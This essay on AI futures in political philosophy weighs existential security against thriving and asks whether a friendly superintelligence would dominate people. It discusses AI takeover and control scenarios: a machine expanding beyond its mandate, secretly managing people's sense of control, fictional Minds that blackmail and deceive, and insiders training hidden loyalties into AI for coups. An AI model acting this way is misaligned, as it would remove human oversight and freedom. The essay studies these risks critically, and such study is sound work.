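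Applied to superintelligence, the rule seems to forbid building it for the sake of a utopia. But not building it also has a worst-case forecast, since a society without superintelligence might die in a pandemic that a superintelligence would have stopped. Jonas can reply that he would allow an extreme risk to escape a supreme evil, though not to reach a supreme good. But a company that says it must build superintelligence before a reckless rival does is claiming this exception, and if every company claims it, the rule won't stop any of them. The rule also needs a standard for which forecasts count, because someone can imagine almost any invention ending the world. A reasonable standard would be to count only disasters that somebody can explain step by step, but that would exclude any disaster that only a superintelligence could think of.

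In "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989), the political theorist Judith Shklar proposed that politics should begin from the worst thing people do to each other, which she took to be cruelty, above all cruelty by governments. She wanted every adult to be able to make decisions without fear, but offered no picture of the best life. She thought that freedom from fear required dividing and limiting power. Shklar and Jonas both put avoiding the worst first, but they would probably disagree about a strong world authority that prevented catastrophes. Jonas considered whether an autocracy might be better at imposing the sacrifices that survival demands, while Shklar would see that autocracy as the main danger.

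Toby Ord's goal in *The Precipice* (2020) is existential security, a lasting condition in which the risk of extinction or of an irreversible collapse of human prospects is very low. The condition has to last because surviving one dangerous period is not enough if the risk stays high afterwards. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries. If it halved every century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be about 70%. Kenneth Boulding's "stable peace" is a similar idea from peace research, a condition in which war is so unlikely that nobody really takes it into account.

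A practical argument for putting security first is that people agree about disasters more readily than about ideals, as Popper also thought. Scholars' definitions of peace provide some evidence for this. Anderson (2026), in *A working orientation for The Future of Peace*, describes a review by Christian Davenport, Erik Melander and Patrick Regan of 23 influential conceptions of peace. The absence of violence was the only element that appeared in nearly all of them. Scholars variously added trust, justice, political freedom, reconciliation and order. A vision limited to preventing catastrophe could therefore win support from people who would reject each other's utopias.

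However, people agree less about preventing disaster than they seem to, and an author who relies on shared fear may find that readers share it only in the abstract. Galtung accepted that it is easier to get consensus on negative peace but thought this a poor reason to concentrate on it. His critic Herman Schmid had argued that research into negative peace suited the powerful, who gain most from quiet. People who agree that a disaster would be terrible may also disagree about whether it is likely. The physicist Michael Nielsen suspects that economists find talk of human extinction less convincing than physicists and chemists do because training in economics gives little feeling for how much destructive potential is hidden in the physical world. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) adds that evidence may not settle the matter, because any route to catastrophe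 that people can describe in detail was found without superhuman intelligence and so cannot show what a superintelligence could do.

### The case for thriving

In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced existential hope as the counterpart of existential risk. They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn in a story. An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before, and existential hope is the chance of one. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of that expected value. If a tyranny conquered the world and left people only a slight chance of escaping, its victory would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived, and a later escape would be an existential eucatastrophe.

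The definitions show that a list of dangers is an incomplete guide to what might change the future, but not that thriving should come first. They also make security and thriving less distinct, because a society that removed a large risk of extinction would greatly raise the expected value of its future. Ranking the two aims requires comparing how much each could add to that value.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares security and thriving with a simple model, in which the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. *S* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. *F* is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, one that goes about as well as we could realistically hope.

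MacAskill gives an example, which he says is close to his own views, in which we have an 80% chance of surviving and, if we survive, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that future, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future's value. Leaving the risk unchanged and making the surviving futures as good as possible would give an 80% chance of gaining the missing 90%, which is a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would be as good as removing the risk.

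In general, solving survival adds (1 − *S*) × *F*, and solving flourishing adds *S* × (1 − *F*). The second is larger whenever *S* is larger than *F*. The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's numbers, and the other rows show how the answer changes with different numbers.

| Chance of surviving | Value of the future given survival | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making the future as good as possible | Second gain divided by first |
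|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

Security should come first if survival is unlikely or if survivors will probably do very well anyway. Most of the disagreement is about how well survivors would do. Someone who thinks that a peaceful Earth without disease or poverty would be nearly as good as a future can get, and that people will probably build it if they survive, would put *F* near 90%. MacAskill thinks the best futures may be so much better that this world would achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. How much better they could be depends on questions in ethics, such as whether value keeps growing with the number of happy lives. Nobody can settle *F* by collecting data, so the ratio of 36 depends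 on a guess about it.

MacAskill gives another argument about scale, crediting Philip Trammell. A world that narrowly escapes destruction is probably badly coordinated or run, so its future is likely to be worse than average, and saving it is worth less than the model suggests. This seems plausible, though people might also learn something from a narrow escape. *F* could also be negative. If the future were likely to hold more suffering than good, raising *S* would make matters worse.

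The comparison so far has assumed that one problem or the other could be solved completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill calls tractability, how much progress a given effort produces, the strongest argument against his position, and for that reason he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. If the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing (*F*) is 10%, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising *F* from 10% to 10.125% adds the same amount. Security work is therefore the better use of a budget only if it would raise survival by more than eight times as many percentage points as the same budget would raise flourishing.

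A gap of that size is easy to imagine. People working on survival can test a dangerous AI system, stockpile a vaccine or track an asteroid, and can sometimes tell whether they succeeded. People working on flourishing have to change something that will still matter centuries later. A reformer in 1500 who wanted to improve life in 2000 would have struggled to know where to start. MacAskill answers that the arrival of superintelligence may be an unusual opportunity, because decisions about who holds power, what values the machines have and what rights digital minds get could last a very long time. He also argues that flourishing is more neglected, so the first efforts may achieve more. This argument is fair, although people sometimes neglect a problem because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

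If the multiplication is the only rule, it also permits bets that Jonas would forbid. Suppose a safe plan guarantees humanity's survival but leads to a future worth 10% of the best, while a risky plan has a 50% chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 90%. The safe plan scores 0.10 and the risky one 0.45, yet most people would think it monstrous to choose the risky plan on everyone's behalf. MacAskill writes that he is not claiming people should always maximise the good whatever the means, and that special obligations to people alive today generally favour survival. The model leaves out those obligations, so an author who uses it to defend thriving has to add them.

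### How security alone can produce a dystopia

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how much people might have to give up for security. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they cannot put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from common materials. Physicists could not have known in advance that bombs would require rare material and large factories.

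He does not claim that a black ball exists. His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless they leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. The default condition has three features:

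- states have only a limited capacity to prevent crimes before they happen
- states have only a limited capacity to solve global problems together
- people have diverse motives, and a few of them want to cause destruction

If a cheap weapon can kill millions, stopping 99% of attackers is not enough. Bostrom considers a remedy he calls the high-tech panopticon. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, which he ironically names the "freedom tag". Computers would interpret the recordings in real time and alert an officer if someone appeared to be making a weapon, and the officer could send a team to intervene. Bostrom warns that such a system could support tyranny, but he argues that a world where such weapons are possible might have no better option.

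Nielsen calls the same danger "recipes for ruin", meaning instructions that are simple and cheap to follow and would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to get weapons that would kill nearly everyone. He thinks people will probably discover such recipes eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. A perfectly obedient machine would not help if a group like Aum Shinrikyo owned it. He presents this as his opinion and does not argue for it in detail, because the argument would be far longer than the rest of his essay.

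Superintelligence would also make it practical to watch everyone all the time. No state could employ enough people to do this, but machines could do it without tiring or sympathising with a suspect.

A society with freedom tags could have an almost perfect negative peace, with no murder, war or terrorism, and still be a dystopia for the reasons Galtung gave for distrusting "law and order". A system that detects someone growing a dangerous virus could also detect someone organising a strike if its operators told it to. Perfect enforcement would also make unjust laws much harder to change. People who helped slaves escape, or who lived as gay couples where the law forbade it, depended on the authorities not seeing everything, and their example later persuaded others that the law was wrong.

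MacAskill's model helps limit what such security could be worth. Suppose a panopticon raised the chance of survival from 80% to 100%. If the future given survival had been worth 10% of the best possible future, the expected value before was 8%, so the panopticon would make things worse if it brought the future's value below 8%. If survivors had been expected to reach 50%, the break-even point would be 40%. In both cases, losing a fifth of the future's value cancels the gain, and a permanent tyranny could easily destroy more. Ord's concept of an existential catastrophe includes a dystopia that people can never leave, so a society that built one to escape extinction would still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

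Defenders of surveillance could propose a more modest system, in which a machine looks only for weapons of mass destruction, reveals nothing else and deletes the rest. This would be much better than the original if people could be confident it worked as promised, but ordinary citizens could not check what a superintelligence was looking for. A law ending the surveillance after ten years would also be weak protection, because the people it was meant to restrain could watch anyone who tried to enforce it.

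Whether a society needs anything like this depends on the available defences. Nielsen points out that a recipe for ruin is ruinous only in certain environments. A pathogen that would kill most of one population may do nothing in another that has immunity. A weapon is also less dangerous if the defence against it is invented first. A society that invested early in vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software could leave people far more privacy. Nielsen also considers the possibility of dominant recipes for ruin, against which no defence works and the only protection is to keep people from discovering them. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, a society would have to restrict research as well as weapons, and would give up a good deal of its science for security.

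### Positive alignment and the worry about paternalism

A similar disagreement has begun among people who build AI systems. In May 2026, a group including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the University of Oxford proposed changing what developers aim for. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls most existing work "negative alignment" because it tries to stop systems from causing harm. The paper reports that early language models refused almost no harmful requests, while current ones refuse more than 97%, but it argues that a system can pass every safety test and still be bad for the people who use it.

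If a chatbot warmly praises a man's hopeless business plan, it has not insulted anyone or helped anyone build a weapon, but the man may lose his savings. Developers can write rules against flattery and other bad habits, but they often notice a habit only after it has done damage. Laukkonen and colleagues describe this using the idea of an attractor, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for a state that a system tends to settle into, as a ball settles into a valley. Safety rules push a system away from bad attractors and leave it in a wide region of behaviour that is merely not unsafe. Positive alignment would add good attractors, so that the system settled into behaviour that supports people's health, relationships, character and sense of purpose. They suggest pursuing this at each stage of development, from selecting training data to testing the finished system.

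They model this on psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying mental illness and only later began to study what makes a life go well. They cite findings that methods from positive psychology can also reduce psychiatric symptoms, and they hope that training AI systems for good behaviour will likewise prevent some bad behaviour. Those findings are about people, so they are at most a reason to test the idea on AI systems.

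Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal raises a concern about paternalism. Somebody has to decide what flourishing is before they can train a system to promote it. A developer could push a billion users towards its own hidden values and present this as kindness. Laukkonen and colleagues try to avoid this by letting users and their communities choose the goals. One person may want a system that simply follows instructions, while another may want one that holds them to a promise to drink less. The second person has asked for the interference, so the system is guiding them with their consent. Laukkonen and colleagues also call for many separate centres of oversight, so that no single company or government defines the good life for everybody.

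Consent answers the worry best when the user understands what they are agreeing to and can easily change their mind. The man who wants to drink less knows roughly what he will hear from the system, and he can switch it off. If someone asks a system far more capable than they are to make them wiser, it is harder to say what they have agreed to, and the system's guidance may produce their later approval. Galtung's complaint about human rights also applies if companies let users choose among ten versions of flourishing but do not share the power to decide which ten.

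Negative alignment isn't neutral either, because a developer who trains a system to avoid harm needs a view of what harm is, and that view can be broad. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field of AI safety should cover every harm from AI systems, including bias, loss of privacy and the private concentration of power, as well as terrorism and machines that escape control. Under this definition, security already includes much of what Galtung meant by social justice. Positive alignment then differs mainly when a system could do more for people than avoid harming them, as a good teacher does.

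### A floor and a direction

Laukkonen and colleagues want positive alignment to complement safety work, and MacAskill includes very low existential risk in his description of viatopia. This suggests a way to combine the two framings. An author can set a maximum acceptable level of catastrophic risk, reject every plan that exceeds it, and prefer whichever remaining plan makes life best. This rules out the bet with a 50% chance of extinction however good the prize is, which respects Jonas's objection. The author can still say that safety alone does not make a society good enough.

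Setting a floor for security differs from giving security unlimited priority. If any reduction in risk outweighed any gain in thriving, a society that had made extinction almost impossible would still have to spend its next budget on safety instead of schools or music. To avoid this, whoever sets the floor has to name a level at which the risk is low enough. A risk of one in a thousand per century, for example, leaves about a 90% chance of surviving ten thousand years. Some readers will consider that safe enough and others will consider it reckless, but a specific number gives them something definite to debate.

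Aiming for thriving is useful even for choosing safety measures. Two governments might cut the risk of a pandemic by the same amount, one by filtering the air in buildings and stockpiling vaccines, the other by tracking everybody's movements. If security is the only aim, they have done equally well, but someone who also cares about thriving has a reason to prefer the first. There may be a security reason too. ICIP argues that constant monitoring makes people guarded and wears away the trust that helps a community get through a crisis without violence. If that is right, neglecting thriving may also make a society less secure, which would fit Galtung's expectation that positive peace is the best protection against violence.

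For the combination to work, the floor has to include Shklar's fear as well as Jonas's. A floor that required only a low risk of extinction would allow the panopticon, so a better one would also rule out any power that people cannot hold to account or remove. In most circumstances a society could respect both limits. The framings conflict outright if Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin exist and people can suppress them only through a power that nobody can remove. Every option would then fall below the floor, and an author would have to choose between a serious risk of destruction and a permanent loss of freedom. The model's numbers do not favour either side here, because they depend on how bad the tyranny would be.

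Security and thriving can also conflict over time, because requiring a strict minimum level of security may delay cures for people who are ill now. An author who sets the risk limit very low should expect those people and their families to ask who chose the limit.

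## Who would hold power

A society that rejects any power people cannot remove has to reject it in machines as well as in government. That may rule out having a superintelligence at all, since it could presumably overrule people at any time. Much AI safety research is about giving such a machine goals that would not lead it to do so. Whether people would then be free depends on whether freedom requires only that the machine not overrule them, or that it be unable to.

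### The kindly master

The most familiar view of freedom, which Berlin called negative liberty, is that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard counterexample, in which a well-meaning master has a legal right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to please him becomes freer, but most people would say the slave has only become better at living without freedom.

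The philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to revive the older Roman idea of liberty behind this example, which he described in an interview with Persuasion as not having a "boss". In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates the choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never do. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets everyone say what they like at election time. The worker has latitude, but not liberty, because they speak with the employer's permission.

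Pettit asks that people be secure in their basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Their protection need not be complete, only enough that they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. The test concerns people's reasons, not their feelings, so a cheerful person who has never noticed a master's power still fails it. Social norms are sometimes enough to restrain the powerful without any law.

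The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, in practice, people should try to reduce a master's power over others rather than improve the master's character. This is awkward for AI alignment, which is largely an attempt to give a possible master a good character.

### Sparrow's argument

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once remarked that, if people were lucky, intelligent machines might keep them as pets. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak later welcomed the idea of being the family pet. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that even this best case would be terrible. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

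1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must not be dominated by anything.
3. Anything that can interfere in their choices without their control dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.
5. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The fourth step is the important one. A friendly machine can still dominate people, because domination depends on what the machine can do, not on what it wants to do. Sparrow compares it to a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. He also considers a machine that asks people what they want and acts only on their answers. He says this differs from a government that consults its citizens, because citizens could ultimately overthrow their government. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would depend on its willingness to keep listening and would have good reason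 to keep it pleased.

If Sparrow is right, the odds of catastrophe hardly matter. Luck compares the situation to a flight on which the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives. Passengers could reasonably refuse to board without knowing the chance of a crash.

One objection is that the third step implies that everybody is already unfree. Anyone's neighbours could join together and overpower them, so if the capacity to do this is enough for domination, the neighbours dominate that person. Pettit can answer that the neighbours would first have to find each other, agree on a plan and risk prison, and that these obstacles limit their power. A superintelligence might need no accomplices and might not be deterred by the police. The objection still shows that domination comes in degrees, and that it would matter how many obstacles people could keep in the machine's way.

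In his paper, Pettit answers another rival, Niko Kolodny, who thinks the central wrong is subordination, being placed below another person in a hierarchy. Kolodny traces people's dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of social animals and holds that it can exist only between natural persons. A machine that is not a natural person could not subordinate anyone in his sense, so living under it might be less degrading than living under a human master. But Kolodny accepts that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable too, and if a few people command the machines, those people could still subordinate everyone else.

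### Law, design and the power to switch it off

People might try to bind a superintelligence by law. Republican political theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary, but they agree that some interference is harmless. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, even if she pleads for them sooner. If she asks for them tonight, Bob can refuse without dominating her because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her. People could likewise tell a superintelligence to refuse anyone who asks for help with a bioweapon. But Andrea could call the police if Bob kept the keys for good, while people might have no similar way to make a superintelligence give up its power.

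*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a favourable version of this proposal. Rost, who heads an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, imagines a superintelligence with a narrow constitutional mandate, such as checking that states obey a treaty. Elected governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the machine's role, and must renew it periodically. The machine really tries to do its job. Rost argues that it would still dominate people, because a right to override it is of little use to people who cannot exercise it in practice.

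Central banks show how such oversight normally works. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with help from their own economists they can check whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so legislators can still replace the leaders of a bank that withholds information. Rost says the checks would fail together with a superintelligence, because each depends on the overseers being able to judge the machine's work for themselves.

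Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to judge a superintelligence. The first is opacity, where the method is hidden but could be revealed. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk-scoring program called COMPAS, with written warnings, though its developer kept the method secret. The second is incomprehensibility, where people could see all of the machine's reasoning and still not follow it. Rost expects incomprehensibility, because a superintelligence would be useful precisely for the thinking that people cannot do.

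People can sometimes check an answer that they could not have found themselves. Doctors, for example, can test a drug on patients without knowing how a machine designed it. People could therefore keep real control over work whose results they can see, but they would have less control over an economic policy that takes thirty years to show its effects, especially if the machine can influence the statistics that people use to judge the policy.

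The limits on the machine could also disappear with everyone's consent. Rost describes three ways this might happen:

- legislatures hand over more tasks because the machine did the first ones well
- the machine exceeds its mandate in an emergency, and people approve afterwards because it worked
- the borders between its tasks and everyone else's are vague, so it expands its role in the name of coordination

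None of these requires a dishonest machine or an unreasonable voter.

Another reply is to build the limits into the machine. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost says a superintelligence might be corrigible because it values being so, which brings back the alignment problem, or because its design makes resistance impossible, which nobody has demonstrated at that level of ability. He also leaves open that it might reason its own way to accepting correction. Sparrow doubts that a machine with fixed desires would count as an agent. Luck points out that most people could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. If the machine were not an agent, it could not be a master in Pettit's sense, but whoever fixed its desires could be, so people might still not be free.

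It would be better to give a machine only power that people can really take back. To take it back, they would need to be able to manage without the machine, for example by keeping engineers who could still run the power grid and machines from other makers that could take over. Rost's historical parallel is Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. He resolved the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The people around him expected him to resign and could make trouble if he did not. Several superintelligences might hold each other to similar expectations. People would be safer with several than with one, as long as the machines did not combine against them, but they would still depend on a balance of power in which they were the weakest party.

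### Whether good treatment is enough

A critic could say that Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. His reply is fair, but it does not show that passing the tests matters more than being well governed.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks why this would be so bad. God, on a philosopher's definition, would be at least as powerful and as good as the machine, and nobody could overthrow God either. Anyone persuaded by Sparrow should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects people who want God to exist to reject one of Sparrow's premises instead. But some people accept the conclusion, such as the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that he hoped there was no God.

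Luck's other argument compares two futures in which humanity has become decadent and plans to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the attack goes ahead because the superintelligence cannot act against human interests; in the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second is clearly better. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something could still stop them for the right reasons. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing all of parents' arbitrary power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

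The example shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters. But Luck stipulates that the machine is right, whereas people living under one would have to find out whether it was. Parents are also easier to accept as masters because courts and relatives can intervene, and because children grow up. Luck himself is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

Good treatment by a machine government matters most where the alternative is worse. A family living under a warlord is already dominated, and a machine government that treated them well would give them safety, medicine and probably more freedom than they had. A citizen of a working democracy would give up much more. An author who prefers machine government should present this as a trade, rather than claim that people would be as free as before because they could do what they liked.

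### What the Minds decide in Banks's Culture

Banks's Culture is the best-known attempt to imagine such a trade going well. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy, none of whom are poor or have to work. Most live on artificial rings called Orbitals. Each Orbital normally has a Hub, where an AI, often one of the vastly intelligent Minds, runs transport, manufacturing and maintenance.

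In Banks's Culture, the citizens formally govern. Anyone can call a referendum on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as what Banks calls liaison officers. The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not inviting rude people to parties. A murderer is followed for life by a "slap-drone", a machine that makes sure they never kill again. People who dislike these arrangements may leave, but they lose the Culture's technology.

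The votes can matter, as when ships and habitats voted before the Idiran war on whether to fight. The losing side broke away as a Peace faction, and many of its members never fully returned. But starships need no human crew, and the people aboard rank somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". Banks says that even arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

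The referenda are more reassuring than other events in the novels, where machines sometimes deceive people or act without consulting them. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a famous game player into a mission whose real purpose he does not know. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds manoeuvres a cruel species into a war without asking the citizens. *Excession* also contains the best evidence in the Minds' favour. Reading someone's mind without permission is taboo, and the other Minds shun a ship that does it. Pettit allows that norms can sometimes protect people well enough. But this norm depends on what the machines think of each other, and humans could do little if the Minds stopped enforcing it.

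A vote to dismiss a Hub would have the same problem, because the citizens would need a machine to carry out the result. If the Hub refused, they could hope that other Minds would help them, or move somewhere else that is also run by a Mind. People in the Culture are therefore well protected from a bad master, but have very little protection from having a master at all. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says that the Minds "govern the worlds" in which people live.

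Banks seems to have held two conflicting views. He thought a planned economy could be better than a market if the mass of citizens took a decisive part in setting its goals and designing the plans, but such participation is hard to find in the Culture, whose human officials are liaison officers. He also told Strange Horizons that the Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that its interference in other societies did good. That proof involves statistics, which the Minds are much better placed than anyone else to produce and check.

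*Amputation of Destiny* starts from a passage in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), in which the Culture can meet all its citizens' demands except the wish not to feel useless. Yudkowsky does not accuse the Minds of cruelty, but he thinks the humans have become minor characters in their own civilisation because, from birth, they live among beings who do everything important better than they do. He proposes that humanity avoid creating superhuman persons while it is still growing up, and rely instead on powerful machines that are not persons. This might protect people's standing, but a machine could overrule them without being conscious. His objection is also partly about purpose, which is different from power, since someone living under a master could have more purpose than a citizen of a republic.

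### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes of developing advanced AI. The table sorts them by who is in control.

| Who is in control | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| People, with a superintelligence | Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use it for good or ill |
| People, without one | Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and guarantee everyone an income |
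| | 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research |
| | Reversion | People return to a simpler technology |
| A machine with a limited role | Gatekeeper | It prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little |
| | Protector god | It helps in secret, so that people still feel in control |
| A machine that rules openly | Benevolent dictator | It enforces strict rules, and most people approve |
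| | Zookeeper | It keeps some people alive, and they are miserable |
| Nobody as a whole | Libertarian utopia | People and machines live side by side under property rights |
| No people remain | Conquerors | Machines kill everyone |
| | Descendants | Machines replace people, who see them as worthy heirs |
| | Self-destruction | People destroy themselves before they build a superintelligence |

Several pleasant scenarios fail Pettit's test. The protector god fails it most clearly, because the machine manages even people's sense of control. In the libertarian utopia, people are safe on their own land only as long as much richer and cleverer neighbours respect their property rights. The gatekeeper scenario fails because people can do nearly everything except remove the gatekeeper.

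People control a superintelligence in only one of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, the enslaved god, and there he does not make the controllers answerable to everybody else. The list is not exhaustive, and a thirteenth scenario might have a superintelligence serve an ordinary democracy that can dismiss it. Anyone proposing that scenario would have to explain why the machine could not refuse and why its operators would not take over.

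### Losing power gradually

Control might also pass to machines without anyone deciding to hand it over. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. If machines did the work instead, institutions would no longer need people to run, and people's votes and spending would influence them less.

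Companies need workers, and workers influence what companies make by spending their wages. If machines did the work more cheaply, less income would go to workers, and companies would cater more to the machines' owners, and eventually perhaps to the machines themselves as buyers. A company that kept employing people out of principle would lose business to competitors that used machines.

Culture has always depended on people to create it and pass it on, so customs that ruined everyone who adopted them tended not to last. Machines could create and spread stories, slogans and beliefs much faster. Those that spread well among people and machines would be the ones to survive, whether or not they were good for anybody.

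States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is one reason rulers make concessions to them. Some governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can neglect them. A government that taxed automated companies and used machines as police and clerks would be in a similar position, and a general strike would put little pressure on it.

Each of these changes would make the others harder to correct. Voters might want to tax the automated companies, but the companies could pay for lobbying and for the media that voters rely on. None of this would require a machine to rebel. As in Forster's story, people would depend on a system that could by then run without them.

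People could live off capital, as retired people already do, and a country could give every citizen a share in its machines. This would help a great deal, but shares have value only while a state enforces ownership, and the state would have less reason to care about the owners. Retired people today also have working relatives who share their interest in a decent government.

The theory is harder to defend if machines really are aligned with their users. If everyone had an honest adviser cleverer than any politician, they could ask it whether a new policy would leave them powerless. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people can't always avoid a danger they know about, as arms races show. But good advisers could also help people negotiate and enforce agreements, which is how they get out of such races. Nobody knows whether this help would outweigh the pressure to compete.

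Evidence from oil states only partly supports the mechanism. Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Its example suggests that people should secure their votes, legal rights and shares in the machines while governments and companies still need their work, because people will have less bargaining power afterwards.

### A few people with obedient machines

Obedient machines would remedy Sparrow's worry, but they are also the main thing that would let someone seize a country with little human help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wanted to seize a country has so far needed many other people to cooperate. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, for example, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Obedient machines that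 could replace soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly commission military machines that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to that person, and those systems could pass the loyalty on when they help to build their successors. Or the leaders of one AI project could get superhuman help with strategy, weapons and hacking before anyone else has it.

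These are possibilities, not forecasts, and the last depends on one group getting well ahead of its rivals. But they show why "humans in control" is a poor description of a good future. A world in which eight people commanded perfectly obedient superintelligences would be under human control. Kolodny's complaint about subordination, which may not apply to machines, would apply fully to that world, as would Pettit's complaint about domination.

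To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want developers to let outsiders inspect their systems for hidden loyalties and to train the systems not to help with coups, whoever asks. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that a legislature or court doesn't have weaker advice than the executive it is supposed to restrain.

People could still overrule a machine that refuses its owner's orders, as long as it does not resist correction. A soldier who will not fire on a crowd but accepts arrest has stopped a crime without taking power, and a machine could in principle behave the same way. But its owner could then retrain it to obey, so the safeguard would also have to stop any one person from ordering the retraining.

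### Keeping machines as tools

All these difficulties would be smaller if nobody built machines that could rule, which is what the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Developers could still build systems that lacked one of the three, such as a brilliant but narrow program for designing proteins, or a general assistant that does little without instructions. To prevent the combination, he proposes legal limits on the computing power developers may use to train and run AI, with strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

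Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a less restrictive proposal in 2025, which he called humanist superintelligence. He wants AI that far outperforms people on problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy but always serves people, within limits and without a high degree of autonomy.

Aguirre's plan gives up more. No machine would be able to run a whole field of research unsupervised, so some cures would come later or not at all. In return, people would not have to trust a machine's character, because no machine would be able to rule them. Suleyman would keep more of the medical and scientific benefits and give up mainly the machine's independence. But he doesn't show how to maintain the relationship he thinks people should have with a superintelligence, and he acknowledges that containing such a system is an unsolved problem. If a system is capable and general enough,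 a limit on its autonomy may be all that keeps it from being the kind Aguirre wants to ban.

Neither proposal would stop people from misusing tools. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms, none of which is superintelligent, already threaten freedom in Pettit's sense, because they influence people without their noticing and are largely outside those people's control. Keeping AI tool-like would also leave its owners' power intact, so society would still need the protections against coups. And if some of the machines had interests of their own, keeping them permanently subordinate might wrong them.

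Competition would put the most pressure on the limit on autonomy, because a developer can often turn a general assistant into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it access to other software. Companies have a strong reason to do this, since human supervisors are slow and expensive. If one bank's machines had to wait for a person to approve every trade and another's did not, the first bank would soon lose customers. A single company would therefore struggle to keep Suleyman's limits, though they might last if every company had to follow them.

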